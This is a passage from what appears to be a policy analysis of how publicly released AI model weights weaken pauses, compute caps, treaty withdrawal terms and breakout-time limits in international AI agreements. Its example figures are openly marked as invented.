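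If open models lag the leading ones by four months or more, they wouldn't undermine a 90-day wait, because nobody else could download an equally strong model before it ended. During a year-long wait, though, a competitor might be doing the forbidden research with an equally strong open model by the fifth or sixth month, and the company could do the same unless the law covered every model it used. The lag is therefore a rough upper limit on how long such a wait is useful. A developer that wants to publish a new leading model would have to hold back the weights for the whole wait, since otherwise anyone could use the model for AI research from the first day.

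### How long a limit lasts and how parties leave

Some of these limits would have to last for years. Finke examines how an agreement on training compute between the NATO countries and China might end. None of the eight treaties or treaty systems in his survey includes conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a country can leave.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

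The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time that country could start training. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. The START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months' notice and the Washington Naval Treaty two years.

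Strong public weights would let the newcomer move faster than this scenario assumes, because it could train the best open model further on chips it already had. With 1,000 H100s, the training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 would take about a week. One such run might not take the newcomer past the limit, but the newcomer could try several times before the four months were over. Shortening the notice would help members respond but would also make the agreement easier to abandon. Members could instead agree in advance to raise the limit together temporarily if an outsider passed it.

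A rising floor would give the leading country more reason to leave the agreement. If the agreement stopped only the leading companies, open models would reach the cap after about six months, and those companies would have no advantage for the remaining four and a half years of Finke's term. The United States would probably lose the most, since it has most of the leading closed models. Countries that had relied on open models would lose much less and might be happy to stay.

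If an open model from outside the agreement then passed the cap, members could download it too, so they wouldn't fall behind in what they could run unless the agreement forbade its use. They could still fall behind in the ability to train its successor, and a government might well call that an extraordinary event. The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 is a precedent. President George W. Bush justified it partly by the danger of missile attacks from terrorists and rogue states, which the treaty with Moscow did not bind.

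Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Public weights make that condition harder to meet, because they give every country a strong model to start from. If members could stop further open releases everywhere, the floor would at least stop rising, and members would have one less reason to leave.

Released weights also complicate the decision to relax a limit. One condition Finke considers for doing so is a period without AI-related incidents. But people could keep causing harm with old open models long after developers had learned to make new ones safe. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit might cause incidents deliberately, which would be easy with a downloaded model.

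### Limits set by breakout time

Negotiators could also choose a limit by breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from what is already available to a dangerous capability. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, negotiators might aim for two or three years, because progress is so hard to predict that the true breakout time could be much shorter than they estimate.

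If a violator starts with a model that scores S and improves it by v points a year, the breakout time to a dangerous level K is

T = (K − S) ÷ v.

The violator can always start from the best open model, so S is never lower than the floor. If it can steal or legally obtain a stronger closed model, S is higher. Governments can lengthen T by deleting closed models above the floor or by limiting chips to reduce v.

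The formula is too optimistic if stronger models help people do AI research. In that case v increases along the way, and the last few points take less time than the first. The next table puts the dangerous level at 130 and compares a steady 10 points a year with a rate that is 10 at a score of 100 and doubles with every 20 points. For the second case,

T ≈ 2.885 × (2^((100 − S) ÷ 20) − 0.354).

All the numbers are invented:

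| Best model the violator can get | Score | Years at a steady rate | Years at an increasing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak models, with no strong public weights | 60 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| The present open model | 90 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| The present closed model | 100 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| A later open model, after long negotiations | 110 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If governments delete the closed model at 100, a violator has to start from 90, which adds about a year in either case. Governments can't get close to the figures in the first row, because nobody can withdraw the open model. If the floor rises to 110 while they negotiate, a target of three years becomes much harder to reach. At the increasing rate, they would have to slow a violator to about a third of the assumed speed, and nobody knows how large a cut in its chips that would take.

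An agreement of this kind would have to change with the evidence. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the parties could delete their strongest closed models and return to weaker ones, but not below the floor. If someone published a model above the permitted level, the parties could respond only by lowering the number of chips anyone may hold. Iran's enriched uranium was easier to deal with, because inspectors could count it and the country could ship it abroad. A strong model may also help a violator build a stronger one, whereas uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more of it.

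The following table compares the limits:

| Kind of limit | Effect of the floor | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Pause by one company | Open models keep improving, and a pause as long as the lag could let them draw level | A joint pause that covers open developers, with outside checks on dates |
| Pause by one country | Foreign open models probably match its frontier after six or seven months | The other leading country's participation, or a slowdown instead of a full stop |
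| Compute cap with audits | Models already public escape the audits, and a high threshold misses new ones | A threshold near 10²⁴ FLOP and no publication before the final audit |
| Capability threshold | Open models cross it some months after closed ones | An earlier trigger, and a lower threshold for publication |
| Ceiling on superintelligence | Little at first, but every published model limits how far the ceiling can later come down | A lower ceiling for published weights, and someone to enforce it |
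| Deployment limit | Covers hosted services but not private copies | Equal delays before publication, and controls on large-scale computing |
| Limit by breakout time | Gives every violator an advanced starting point | Tighter chip limits whenever the floor rises |
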